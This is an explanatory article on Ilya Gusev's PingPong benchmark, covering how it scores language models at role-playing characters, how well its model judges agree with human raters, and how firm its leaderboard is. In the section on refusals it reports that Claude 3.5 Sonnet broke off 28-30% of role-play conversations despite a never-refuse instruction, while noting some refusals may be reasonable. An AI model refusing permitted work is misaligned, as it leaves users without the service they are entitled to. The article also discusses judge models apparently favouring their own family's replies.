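# PingPong: Ilya Gusev's Benchmark for Role-Playing Language Models

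## What is PingPong and how does it test a model?

PingPong is a benchmark that measures how well a language model plays a fictional character in a written conversation, in English or Russian. Ilya Gusev, an independent researcher in Amsterdam, introduced it in the paper *PingPong*, which he first posted on 10 September 2024 and last revised on 9 April 2025. Gusev had earlier built tools for Russian text, including a word-stress detector and a poem generator. He also publishes the Saiga family of Russian-language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

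A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that anyone can compare different models on the same tasks. Arithmetic answers can be checked against a key, but there is no key for a good reply from a fictional detective. People could mark the replies, but they would have to start again with every new model, and new models arrive every few weeks. Many developers therefore have another language model, called a judge, mark the replies by following written instructions on what to look for. A judge is cheap and fast, but its marks are useful only to the extent that they agree with those of human readers.

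Gusev designed the test with character chat services in mind. On these sites, the best known of which is Character.AI, people choose a character and talk to it for entertainment. They want it to stay in role without being dull, which they judge over several exchanges. Most tests available in 2024 were narrower. Some scored a single answer to a single question, which cannot show whether a model drifts out of character by the fourth reply. Others supplied a prewritten conversation and asked for the next line, which cannot show how a model continues after its own earlier mistakes.

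Fixed questions published on the web can also end up in the training data of later models, so a high score may reflect memorization. To avoid this, Gusev has a model write new user messages for every conversation. The characters and situations are still the same for every model tested, so a developer could still train on those.

Wu, Sun and colleagues, in *RAIDEN Benchmark*, shared Gusev's complaint about the lack of role-play tests built around dialogue instead of question-answering. They built a dataset of more than 40,000 utterances across 135 characters. PingPong has far fewer characters and no stored dialogue.

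### One run, step by step

Three roles make up the test. The player is the model under test, and it answers as a given character. The interrogator imitates a user and writes the other side of the conversation. The judges read the result and score it. The word "interrogator" recalls Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person, but here nobody has to guess anything: all three parts belong to machines, and the only question is how well the player performs. In the current design, benchmark version 2, the roles look like this:

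| Role | Model | What it receives | What it writes | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | the model under test | the character card and the conversation so far | the character's replies | 0.6 |
| Interrogator | GPT-4o Mini | the situation, a short character summary and the conversation so far | the user's messages | 0.8 |
| Judge ensemble | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | the character card and the finished conversation | explanations and scores | 0.1 |

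A character card is the text that describes the character to the player, sometimes with sample dialogue to show how the character talks. A situation is an instruction to the interrogator about what the imitated user wants or tries to do. The player never receives the situation, so it has to work out from the user's messages where the conversation is going, as it would on a real chat service.

The interrogator writes a message as a user in the given situation would, and the player replies in character. The interrogator then responds to that reply, and the conversation continues for a handful of turns. Because each message depends on the reply before it, two players given the same character and situation soon have different conversations. This makes the test more like real use but also a little less even, since one player may get easier questions than another.

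The paper is slightly inconsistent about how much the interrogator knows. In describing the method, Gusev gives the interrogator only the situation, because a real user knows less about a character than the model playing it. But the prompt in the appendix also has a slot for a short summary of the character. The difference is small, and the prompt is arguably more realistic, because people on role-playing services have usually read at least a line about the character they choose. The prompt is also the better guide for anyone rebuilding the test.

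PingPong pairs each of 8 characters with each of 8 situations, which makes 64 conversations. Every model gets the same 64 pairings, so they all face the same difficult characters. The judges score 288 player turns per model, an average of 4.5 per conversation. That is too few to reveal problems, such as forgotten details, that a user will run into when returning to the same character every evening for a month.

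Testing one model costs less than $3, or under five cents a conversation, so a hobbyist who has trained a small model at home can afford to run the benchmark. The low price also explains the modest sample of 288 turns, which carry less information than 288 independent turns would. Turns from one conversation share a character, a situation and a mood, so a player that does badly in the second turn will probably do badly in the third too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of turns by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between scores within one conversation. For example, with 4.5 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the 288 turns would be equivalent to about 105 independent ones. If the turns of a conversation always received the same score, they would be equivalent to 64.

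A language model picks each next piece of text at random from candidates with different probabilities, and the temperatures in the table set how strongly it favours the likelier ones. If one word is twice as probable as another at temperature 1, the ratio at temperature T is 2 to the power 1/T, which is about 2.4 to 1 at the interrogator's 0.8, about 3.2 to 1 at the player's 0.6, and 1,024 to 1 at the judges' 0.1. The imitated users therefore vary from run to run, as people do, while a judge that reads the same conversation twice will nearly always give the same marks.

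### What the judges score

Each judge marks every one of the player's turns on three criteria, with a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Character consistency:** does the reply fit the character as the card describes him or her?
- **Entertainment value:** is the reply engaging, or would a user be bored by it?
- **Language fluency:** is the language free of mistakes?

Fluency matters more in Russian than in English, where most current models make few errors. A model that has learned mostly from English text can get a Russian case ending wrong, or produce a sentence that is grammatical but that no Russian speaker would say.

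The prompt also requires the judge to quote from the conversation and explain its view on each criterion before giving a number. Language models produce text from left to right, so the number can depend on the quotation and explanation that come before it. The quotation also lets a person who doubts a score check the line it is based on.

In addition to the three scores, the judge flags whether the player refused to continue. Gusev uses these flags to calculate a refusal ratio, the share of conversations with a refusal. This ratio matters mainly for some of Anthropic's Claude models.

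In one example from the paper, the character is Makise Kurisu, a young neuroscientist from the Japanese visual novel *Steins;Gate* who is brilliant, proud and quick to take offence. The player is Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. In this situation, the interrogator must imitate a user who tries to convince Kurisu that she is a bot.

This is awkward to ask of a player because the user is right. Kurisu is a person and, within the story, has every reason to find the idea absurd, but a language model writes her text, and developers commonly train such models to say so when asked. Staying in character conflicts with that training, and the character card includes only the instruction to stay in character.

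In an invented example, a user tells Kurisu that she answers too quickly and too neatly to be human. A good reply might have her scoff at the evidence, point out that a fast answer proves only that the question was easy, and demand a proper experiment. A judge could quote that demand, note that a proud scientist would respond this way, and give 5 for consistency. The joke about the easy question might earn a 4 for entertainment, and fluency gets a 5 because the language has no mistakes.

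Now suppose the player drops the role, agrees that it is an AI model and offers its help. Fluency still gets a 5 because the grammar is faultless. Consistency should fall to 1, since nothing on the card supports the admission, and entertainment might get a 2. This honest answer would be right for a general assistant, but it lowers the model's score here because PingPong measures role-playing.

The refusal flag can be harder to set. If Kurisu snaps that she has had enough of this nonsense and will not discuss it further, only the character has refused, and the reply may even be very good. A judge has to distinguish this from a player that drops the role and declines to continue, and the two can look similar in a short, curt message.

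### From one judge to two

In version 1 of the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both the interrogator, which wrote the user's messages, and the judge, which scored the replies on a 10-point scale. Gusev chose this model for its results on Judgemark, a test of how well models judge creative writing.

Judgemark was a sensible place to look for a judge because it tests what PingPong requires, which is scoring one text at a time. This is harder for a model than picking the better of two texts. According to EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, each candidate judge scores 19 pieces of creative writing from each of 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The candidate's final mark is the average of four quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two measure how well the judge's scores correlate with established rankings of the same models, and the other two measure how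 clearly the judge separates strong writers from weak ones.

The four do not include a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. EQ-Bench reports this "self bias" and bias towards models of the same family in separate columns, with a warning that both figures rest on small samples. A model could thus rank near the top of Judgemark and still score its own prose too generously. This gap matters for a benchmark with a single judge, which will sooner or later have to score models from that judge's family. Creative writing also differs somewhat from conversation, and a passage that reads well on the page can be tiresome as a chat message.

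In version 1, the same model played the user and judged the replies, which caused two problems. A model needs the full character card to judge whether a reply fits the character, so the simulated user also had access to the whole card, which few real users have. Using an expensive model for both roles was also wasteful, because writing a plausible chat message takes much less ability than judging one.

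Version 2 of the benchmark uses different models to play the user and to judge. GPT-4o Mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, plays the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still a judge, now alongside OpenAI's larger GPT-4o, so that the biases of one company's model do not determine the result alone. The scoring scale drops from ten points to five. Separate models can also run at different temperatures, so the user's messages can vary without making the scoring more random.

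Scores from version 1 can't be converted to version 2 scores by simple division, because the simulated user and the judging changed along with the scale.

### How the final score comes about

PingPong averages the two judges' scores for each criterion, and the mean of the three averages is the model's basic score. If one judge gives the good reply from Kurisu 5 for consistency, 4 for entertainment and 5 for fluency, and the other gives it 4, 4 and 5, the averages are 4.5, 4 and 5, and the turn scores 4.5. The invented reply in which the player admits to being a model, with 1, 2 and 5 from both judges, scores about 2.7.

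The second figure is rather high for a reply that has wrecked the scene, because all three criteria count equally. When nearly every model writes correct sentences, fluency scores hardly vary, which narrows the gaps between overall scores. If one model scores 0.6 higher than another on both consistency and entertainment, and they tie on fluency, its overall score is only 0.4 higher. Readers who care mostly about one quality are better off looking at that criterion by itself.

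The next step concerns length, because longer replies tend to get higher scores whether or not they are better. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the public ranking Chatbot Arena, recalculated its results from human votes with answer length and formatting held constant, and the order of the models changed. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues describe a notable bias towards longer responses when a model compares two answers. They divide an answer's appeal into a part that does not depend on length, such as whether it is correct and consistent, and a part that grows with the amount of information. Neither result applies directly to PingPong, whose judges mark one conversation at a time, but they probably favour longer replies to some extent too.

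Gusev therefore also calculates a length-normalised score. He lowers the score of any model whose typical reply is longer than the median across all models. Models with shorter replies get no bonus. The paper does not give the formula for the deduction, so readers cannot recompute the adjusted scores from the paper alone.

The length penalty is fair when a model pads its replies, but in role-play a reply may also be long because it describes a room or a gesture, which some users want. The penalty treats both cases the same way. It also makes each model's result depend on the other models tested, because adding a batch of new models that write long replies would raise the median length and reduce the penalty for some older models.

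## How well do the judge models agree with people?

To check the judges, Gusev had five native Russian speakers score a sample of conversations from version 1 of the benchmark, 250 in English and 265 in Russian. The English conversations came from 13 player models and the Russian ones from 16. The raters scored both languages and were paid $15 an hour. Gusev averaged their scores and measured how closely each candidate judge model's scores followed the averages.

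PingPong measures agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. If a person ranks four replies A, B, C, D from best to worst and a judge ranks them B, A, C, D, then A and B are each one place off, and the squared differences in rank total 2. For n items without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × total / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If the judge also swaps C and D, the total rises to 4 and the correlation falls to 0.6.

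PingPong's judges are close to that second case. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that the judge and the people agree on the better of two randomly chosen replies about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that scores every reply one point higher than people do still gets a correlation of 1. That offset is harmless if the aim is to rank models, but it misleads anyone who reads a 4.5 as an absolute grade.

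The first version of the paper used a single annotator, and the averaged judges reached 0.647 and 0.669 in the two languages. With five annotators, the figures fell to 0.604 in English and 0.612 in Russian. The drop is a little surprising, because averaging five people's ratings partly cancels out individual quirks and should make the ratings easier to predict. The first annotator's ratings were probably closer to the judges' than most people's would be, so the later figures are the better guide.

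| Final score, final revision | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ensemble against the five-person average | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Best single judge against the five-person average | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| One annotator against another | 0.22 to 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators | 0.25 | 0.34 |

If the 250 items were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.604 would run from about 0.51 to 0.68. The real interval is probably wider, because items from the same player model are not fully independent.

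### Are two judges better than one?

On the final score, the two-judge ensemble agrees with people better than the best single judge does, by 0.05 in English and 0.06 in Russian. Because all the judges scored the same items, this comparison is more reliable than the margin above suggests. On fluency, the ensemble does no better than the best single judge.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) had already tested the idea of pooling judges. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human verdicts more than GPT-4 did, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.763 against 0.627. The panel's ranking of models was also closer to Chatbot Arena's, with a Pearson correlation of 0.917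 against 0.817 for GPT-4, and the panel cost about an eighth to a seventh as much.

Two results in the same study weaken the case somewhat. On another question set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel, 0.873 to 0.867. GPT-4's poor result on the first set was partly due to its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, so the original prompt could account for most of the panel's lead there. Checking a factual answer against a reference is also much simpler than judging whether a role-played character is entertaining.

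Averaging two judges' scores helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If the judges correlate with people at a and b, and with each other at s, their average correlates with people at (a + b) / √(2(1 + s)), provided their scores are equally spread out. With a = 0.55 and b = 0.52, which are close to the English figures, the average reaches 0.604 when s is 0.57 but only 0.564 when s is 0.8. As s approaches 1, it falls toward 0.535, which is below the better judge's 0.55.

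Later work found that judge models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, on three language inference datasets. In two of these, a model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The datasets have 100 human labels per item, so the majority view is well established. In the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Under the same correction that applies to turns from one conversation, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

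In that study the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. On one dataset the panel scored 77.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. The result counts less against PingPong's approach because PingPong combines judgments differently. Kohli's judges voted for a category, so a weak majority could outvote one good judge. PingPong averages the grades of two judges, so a good judge always keeps half the influence. A second judge also adds more than any later one. By the same formula, two judges with that correlation would be worth about 1.4 votes, and no number of similar judges would get past 2.6.

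*Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (April 2026) reported a strong rank correlation between human ratings and the mean of three judges' scores, including on role-playing. Scores from DeepSeek-R1 alone, one of the three, had a similar distribution. So averaging seems to do no harm in this kind of task, though the gain may be small.

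Gusev's choice of GPT-4o as the second judge is open to question. In English, its scores correlated with people's at 0.517, which put it outside the top two judges and below Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.546. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama would probably have changed little. If the correlation between the two judges stayed at 0.57, the formula would give the new pair a correlation with people of about 0.62.

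A judge's own score also doesn't fully show how useful it is on a panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) searched for better panels of five and seven judges on four datasets. They started with the most accurate individual judges and replaced at most two, removing judges ranked between first and sixth and adding judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%. The strong judges they removed had mostly duplicated one another. Choosing the best partner for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would require comparing pairs of judges, not just looking at their individual correlations.

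### Why fluency in English is so hard to check

The correlation on English fluency is only 0.250. This has two likely causes, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the judges are poor at recognising correct English.

One explanation is that modern models make few mistakes in English grammar, so the scores vary little. If nine replies out of ten deserve a 5, the ranking depends on the tenth reply and on small differences of opinion about the rest. When a person marks down one slightly stiff phrase and the judge marks down another, the correlation falls sharply, even though both gave nearly everything full marks.

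The other is that all five annotators were native speakers of Russian, so they rated the English replies in a foreign language. A fluent second-language reader can easily tell whether a reply is funny or out of character, but will sometimes miss an unnatural preposition or object to a normal idiom. The study can't show whether native English speakers would have agreed more with the judges or exposed real errors in the judges' marks.

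The weak result for English fluency has a limited effect on the English ranking, because fluency barely changes the overall score. The Russian fluency score deserves more attention, because the annotators were well placed to notice mistakes in their own language.

### How much do people agree with each other?

The human annotators did not agree with each other very much. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected from random scoring, was 0.34 in Russian and 0.25 in English. This means they disagreed about two-thirds as much as random scorers would in Russian, and three-quarters as much in English. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.667 before one draws even tentative conclusions. Differences in strictness may explain part of the shortfall, because alpha also falls when two annotators rank items in the same order but one gives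 lower scores. But the correlations between pairs of annotators, which ignore strictness, are modest too.

The judge ensemble's scores correlate at about 0.6 with the average human score, while no two annotators correlate above 0.56 with each other. This comparison favors the judges, because an average of five people is much steadier than one person's score, which partly reflects mood and personal taste.

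A rough calculation puts the two on the same footing. If every pair of annotators correlates at r, a new scorer who correlates at c with each of them will correlate with their average at c × √(5 / (1 + 4r)). Take r = 0.4, near the middle of both ranges. A sixth annotator, no better or worse than the others, has c = 0.4 and would reach 0.55 against the average. The best single judge is at that level. The ensemble's 0.604 corresponds to about 0.44 with each individual annotator, so it predicts the group's opinion slightly better than one more person would. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and only approximate for ranks.)

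Gusev also reports how each annotator correlates with the mean of all five, which overstates agreement because the mean includes the annotator's own scores. If pairs of annotators correlate at 0.4, this figure would be 0.72, but only 0.54 with the annotator's own scores left out of the mean. It would be unfair to expect an outside judge to match the higher figure. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) used this leave-one-out method to measure agreement among five PhD students who rated conversations. Applying it to PingPong's annotations would give a much better standard for the judge models than the pairwise ranges.

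Low agreement can reflect differences in taste rather than careless work. One reader may enjoy a long, melancholy answer that another finds tedious. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which introduced the role-play benchmark PALATE, used both a general scoring guide and guides tailored to individual users, and the tailored guides agreed better with human judgments. PingPong uses one set of instructions for everybody, so its entertainment score is at best a prediction of what an average reader will like, based in this study on an average of five people.

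### Other tests of role-play judges

A few later studies asked models and people to choose between two replies, which avoids the problem that some scorers are stricter than others. For *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), Ding, Feng and colleagues collected pairs of replies to the same conversation and had three annotators decide which was better. GPT-4o, one of PingPong's judges, picked the same reply as people in 69.1% of cases. That is close to the 71% that a Spearman correlation of 0.6 implies, although the two samples have little in common. GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, scored slightly lower at 67.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65.2%.

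Ding and colleagues also trained a small model on human rankings of replies, and it reached 88.3%. The rankers used criteria that overlapped with the test's, which gave the model an advantage that a general model lacks. Still, the result suggests that much of the remaining disagreement is learnable, not just noise in human taste.

Agreement also depends on how difficult the pair is. In *CPO* (2025), five people labelled 200 pairs of multi-turn dialogues. The accuracy of all three judges tested fell as human agreement fell, which is not surprising. It is more worrying that DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the people on only 73.9% of the pairs where all five had made the same choice.

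*From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of memory in role-playing agents, reports more encouraging figures. A GPT-5.1 judge correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with two annotators, who correlated at 0.88 with each other. Each figure compares one scorer with another, so they are directly comparable, and the judge comes close to human level. But the annotators agreed far better than PingPong's did, presumably because the task depended less on taste.

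Such judges may not even understand who is talking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dialogue from novels, screenplays and educational videos. Models read a line by a known character and a reply from an unnamed one, then chose who gave the reply from a short list of described candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

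In one example, Harry Potter wonders to himself why Ron doesn't understand him, and Ron replies that Harry is getting obsessed with his rival Malfoy. A later release of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 75% probability that the speaker was Hermione, because the measured tone sounded like her, and a 10% probability that it was Ron. Zhou and colleagues consider this typical of how the models rely on style and overlook what the situation implies.

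The 68.8% and 90.8% scores aren't directly comparable because people and models answered different questions. The models answered 28,565 items, selected from more than 110,000 by dropping any item where another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability above 50%. The 20 human participants each answered 50 items on which DeepSeek-R1 had been confidently wrong. Both selections favoured items that are hard for models but may be easy for people. The models would surely have done better on ordinary dialogue.

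Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge who can't identify a speaker can't credibly assess how well someone plays the part. This argument has limited force for PingPong, because its judges receive the character card and know which lines the player wrote. But the weakness for surface style carries over. A player that gives Kurisu plenty of scoffing and scientific vocabulary might score well on consistency even when her reaction makes no sense in the scene. Gusev's annotators would have caught some of these cases, which would have lowered the correlation, but the correlation alone doesn't show how many there were.

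### From single replies to whole models

All these studies, like Gusev's, test whether a judge rates individual items correctly. A benchmark's users want to know whether the judge rates models correctly, and a judge can do either without doing the other.

Random errors affect a model's average score less than the score of a single reply. If a judge is off by about one point on each turn, at random, the error in a model's average over 288 independent turns is only about 0.06 points. A judge whose scores have a mediocre correlation with human scores on single replies can therefore rank models quite well.

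Averaging over more turns doesn't reduce a judge's consistent errors. Suppose a judge overrates florid description and scores one model 0.2 points too high on every turn. That model's average will be 0.2 points too high whether it is scored on 288 turns or 288,000. But a bias this small would hardly change the correlation in a mixed sample of replies from many models, where scores range over several points. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a sound ranking and also with one that puts neighbouring models in the wrong order.

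The annotation sample is too small to settle this directly. The 250 English items, if spread evenly, come to about 19 per model. If each model's human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.18 for one model's average and about 0.26 for the difference between two models. The study can support the claim that these readers consider a model with a much higher score better, but it can't confirm a lead of 0.1.

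*RP-Bench*, a community project from 2026, compared people's and judges' ratings of whole models. It collected 2,013 votes from 338 voters on 20 models. Voters in its main arena chose the better of two single replies, and the project turned these choices into a rating for each model. The ratings' correlations with the different model judges' scores ranged from −0.31 to −0.07, so the models that people rated higher did not tend to score higher with the judges.

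With only 20 models, though, a correlation between about -0.45 and 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance. The negative correlations show no detectable agreement between people and the judge models, but they don't establish that the two systematically disagree. The human ratings are also imprecise, with margins about 260 points wide, so the leading models are statistically tied.

The kind of text people read mattered. In a second arena, 116 voters cast 434 votes on complete 12-turn dialogues, and their ratings correlated with a judge's scores for multi-turn sessions at +0.495. The two groups of voters showed little agreement, with their ratings of the models correlating at −0.13. Evidently, a model can win votes with one impressive reply and lose them over a longer conversation. PingPong's judges read the finished conversation before scoring, so the second arena is the fairer comparison, and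 its result is more encouraging for the method. But the uncertainty around +0.495 is large, ranging from just above zero to nearly 0.8.

The project also found that when a judge model compared 168 pairs of replies twice, with the order reversed the second time, it changed its verdict on 64% of them. PingPong avoids this fault because its judges grade one conversation at a time.

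## Which models came out on top, and how firm is the ranking?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the two judges, came first in both English and Russian on version 2 of the benchmark. The best model with freely downloadable weights was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in English and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in Russian. All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the leaderboards in Gusev's paper now mostly show how models from that year compared.

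| Language | Model | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| English | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.65 ± 0.07 |
| English | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.63 ± 0.06 |
| Russian | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.62 ± 0.07 |
| Russian | Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.45 ± 0.07 |

The English lead of 0.02 is smaller than either model's margin of error. If the margins are 95% intervals, the margin for the difference between the two models is √(0.07² + 0.06²), or about 0.09. For a reader with no prior opinion, there is then about a one in three chance that Llama is really the better player on this test.

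In Russian, the gap between Claude and Qwen is 0.17 and the margin for the difference is about 0.10, so the lead is probably real. It is less secure if the margins were calculated as though all 288 turns were independent. If turns in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.5, those margins would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7, and the margin for the difference would grow to 0.16. Both models played the same 64 pairings, so comparing them pairing by pairing would measure the gap more precisely than comparing two separate averages.

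The penalty for long replies can matter more than these gaps. Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger Anthropic model, averaged 4.71 before the penalty, higher than any length-normalised score on either leaderboard. After the penalty it averaged 4.56, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in both languages. Because the average covers three criteria, this 0.15 deduction has the same effect as marking every reply 0.45 points lower for entertainment. Someone who enjoys long, descriptive replies would do better to look at the scores before the penalty, which Gusev also reports.

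### A leader that often refuses

The player's prompt includes an instruction never to refuse, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in 28% of its English conversations (about 18 of 64) and 30% of its Russian ones (about 19 of 64). Each situation and each character appears in only eight conversations per language, so the refusals in either language must involve at least three situations and at least three characters.

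Gusev describes the Claude models as "censored", and his ethics statement discusses mature content. For a user, a model that breaks off more than a quarter of its conversations is a poor role-playing partner, even if it plays the rest well. Some refusals may be reasonable, though, and the refusal ratio alone doesn't show what the simulated user asked for. The ratio may also include a few cases in which the character refused but the model didn't.

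A model can come first despite refusing often because the average of the three criteria has no separate deduction for refusals. The paper does not say whether refused turns count in that average.

If the refusals count, they must occur in fairly few turns, or the judges must score them generously. Suppose a refusal scores about 2.7, like the invented reply in which Kurisu admits to being a model. Even if every other turn got a perfect 5, an average of 4.65 would allow only about 44 refused turns out of 288, or between two and three for each conversation with a refusal. One refused turn in each of those conversations would easily be compatible with that average, since the other turns would need to average 4.78.

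If refused turns don't count, Claude's score covers only the turns in which it played its role. The difference between 4.78 and 4.65 suggests how much this could matter, and it is several times Claude's lead over Llama in English.

If a stricter rule gave every conversation with a refusal a 1 throughout, Claude could not score above 3.9 in English, even with full marks in all the others. That rule would be too harsh on a conversation with three good replies and one refusal, but a service that wants uninterrupted role-play should check the refusal ratio before the score.

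### What happens with other judges and interrogators?

To find out how much the ranking depends on the choice of interrogator and judge, Gusev ran a smaller experiment with eight players. He scored them using six different interrogators with the same judge, and then six different judges with the same interrogator.

He compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. Eight players make 28 pairs, so if two rankings put 21 pairs in the same order and seven in opposite orders, tau is (21 − 7)/28, or 0.5.

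| What changes | Average tau | Pairs in the same order, on average | Lowest tau | Pairs in the same order, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | 0.58 | about 22 of 28 | 0.43 | 20 of 28 |
| Judge | 0.50 | 21 of 28 | 0.14 | 16 of 28 |

The paper's text mislabels the second group of figures, which match its scores for the different judges. A table caption may also misstate which interrogator was kept fixed while the judges changed. It was probably GPT-4o Mini, because the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge are identical to those for GPT-4o Mini as interrogator in the other half of the experiment.

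Most of the disagreement among judges comes from Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. With Haiku included, the choice of judge seems to matter more than the choice of interrogator. Without it, the average agreement among the remaining five judges rises to 0.63, slightly above the figure for interrogators. Haiku's average agreement with the other judges was therefore only about 0.24, and two random rankings of eight players would agree at least that much fairly often.

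The interrogator seems to matter about as much as the judge, provided the judge is reasonably capable. Version 2 averages two judges but has only one interrogator, GPT-4o Mini. A player that happens to respond well to GPT-4o Mini's way of writing has an advantage that a second judge can't remove. Using two interrogators, each for half of the conversations, would reduce this risk and add little expense, since the interrogator only writes short messages.

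Part of the disagreement must also be chance, because even the same interrogator would produce different conversations on a second run. If several of the eight players are nearly equal, a small random change is enough to alter their order. Separating chance from the effect of changing the interrogator would require repeating the test with the same models and calculating tau between the two runs. If that tau were 0.6, changing the interrogator would add almost nothing to the ordinary variation.

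### Do the judges favour their own family?

The same experiment gives some reason to worry about self-preference, a judge model's tendency to overrate its own text or that of related models. With the interrogator fixed, the two Claude judges ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, while the other four judges ranked Llama 3.1 70B first.

If family made no difference and two of the six judges happened to prefer Claude, the chance that those two would be the Claude models is 1 in 15. This is suggestive but weak evidence from one experiment. Models from the same company may also learn similar standards for good dialogue. They would then score each other's writing higher for its qualities, without any special response to their own text. Either way, Anthropic's models get higher scores on the leaderboard from an Anthropic judge than from others.

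Claude 3 Haiku ranked itself third, while the other judges ranked it seventh or eighth. This looks like the clearest case of self-preference, but Haiku's rankings generally differed from the other judges', and a judge that ordered the players at random would place itself in the top three 3 times out of 8. Gemini ranked itself seventh, so self-preference is not universal.

Gusev cites other studies as evidence that models favor their own outputs when judging, and he uses judges from two companies to reduce this bias. Averaging their scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives itself 0.1 points too many and GPT-4o scores it fairly, the average is 0.05 too high.

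That is still more than Claude's 0.02 lead over Llama 3.1 405B in English, which a bonus of 0.04 from its own judge would explain. In Russian, the bonus would have to be 0.34 to explain Claude's lead over Qwen, which is hard to believe when the scores are this close to the top of the scale.

Averaging the judges' scores also does not help companies without a judge on the panel. If each judge scores its own company's models too high, averaging still leaves Anthropic and OpenAI models with half of that bonus, while models from Meta, Alibaba and Google get none. A fairer rule would leave out a judge's scores whenever the player comes from the same company. But then different models would have different judges, and a strict judge would lower the scores of all models except those from its own company. The scores would first have to be adjusted for how strict each judge is.

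Rankings by other models can't settle whether Claude favors its own replies, because the four judges that preferred Llama could also be biased. Comparing Claude's scores with human ratings would help most. If Claude scores its own replies 0.3 points higher than human readers do, but other models' replies only 0.1 points higher, the extra 0.2 suggests self-preference. Version 1 includes human ratings, but probably too few per model to reveal a bias of that size.

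### Does training on creative writing help?

Gusev also suggests that fine-tuning a model for creative writing, which means training a finished model further on literary text, makes it better at role-play. His example is Gemma 2 Ataraxy 9B, a fine-tuned relative of Google's Gemma 2 models. It scored 4.52 in English, compared with 4.51 for Gemma 2 27B, a model three times its size.

A lead of 0.01 means nothing in itself, but keeping up with a much larger model is a respectable result for a small one. The two models differ in both size and training, so comparing them doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped. The natural comparison is with the ordinary Gemma 2 9B. A score of 4.3 for that model would suggest that the fine-tuning was very useful, while a score of 4.5 would suggest that it added almost nothing.

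Model size may matter little on this test. Llama 3.1 405B has 45 times as many parameters as Ataraxy, but its English score is only 0.11 higher. One reason could be that scores are capped at 5, so a model that averages 4.5 can gain at most half a point, and hardly any of that can come from English fluency.

Even a fair comparison of one pair would show only that this particular fine-tuned model is good. Hobbyists publish many fine-tuned models, and the ones that attract attention tend to have done well on some test. Supporting the general claim would require testing several models, each before and after the same kind of training.

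A broader comparison modestly supports the idea that models that write well also play characters well. Across 21 models, PingPong's scores have a rank correlation of 0.53 with those on the Creative Writing benchmark, in which models write fiction. By the same conversion that turns 0.6 into 71%, the two tests would agree on the better of two models about 68% of the time. But with so few models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and it may only mean that generally capable models do better at both.

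### Agreement with another role-play test

The correlation with RPBench-Auto, an automated role-play benchmark, is 0.84, which means the two agree on about 82% of model pairs. The higher figure makes sense because both tests are meant to measure nearly the same thing. This agreement also makes it unlikely that PingPong's ranking is mostly an accident of its 8 characters and 8 situations, since random errors in one test would not reappear in another.

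Both benchmarks rely on model judges, however, so they could share the same errors. If model judges in general overrate elaborate description, a model that writes a lot of it will score well on both benchmarks, and the correlation between them will rise even if people find the description tiresome.

If the two tests had nothing in common except the quality that people recognise, the 0.84 correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with human opinion. Both would then have to be at least 0.84, which would be excellent. But because the judges may also share preferences that people don't have, the 0.84 doesn't guarantee any agreement with people.

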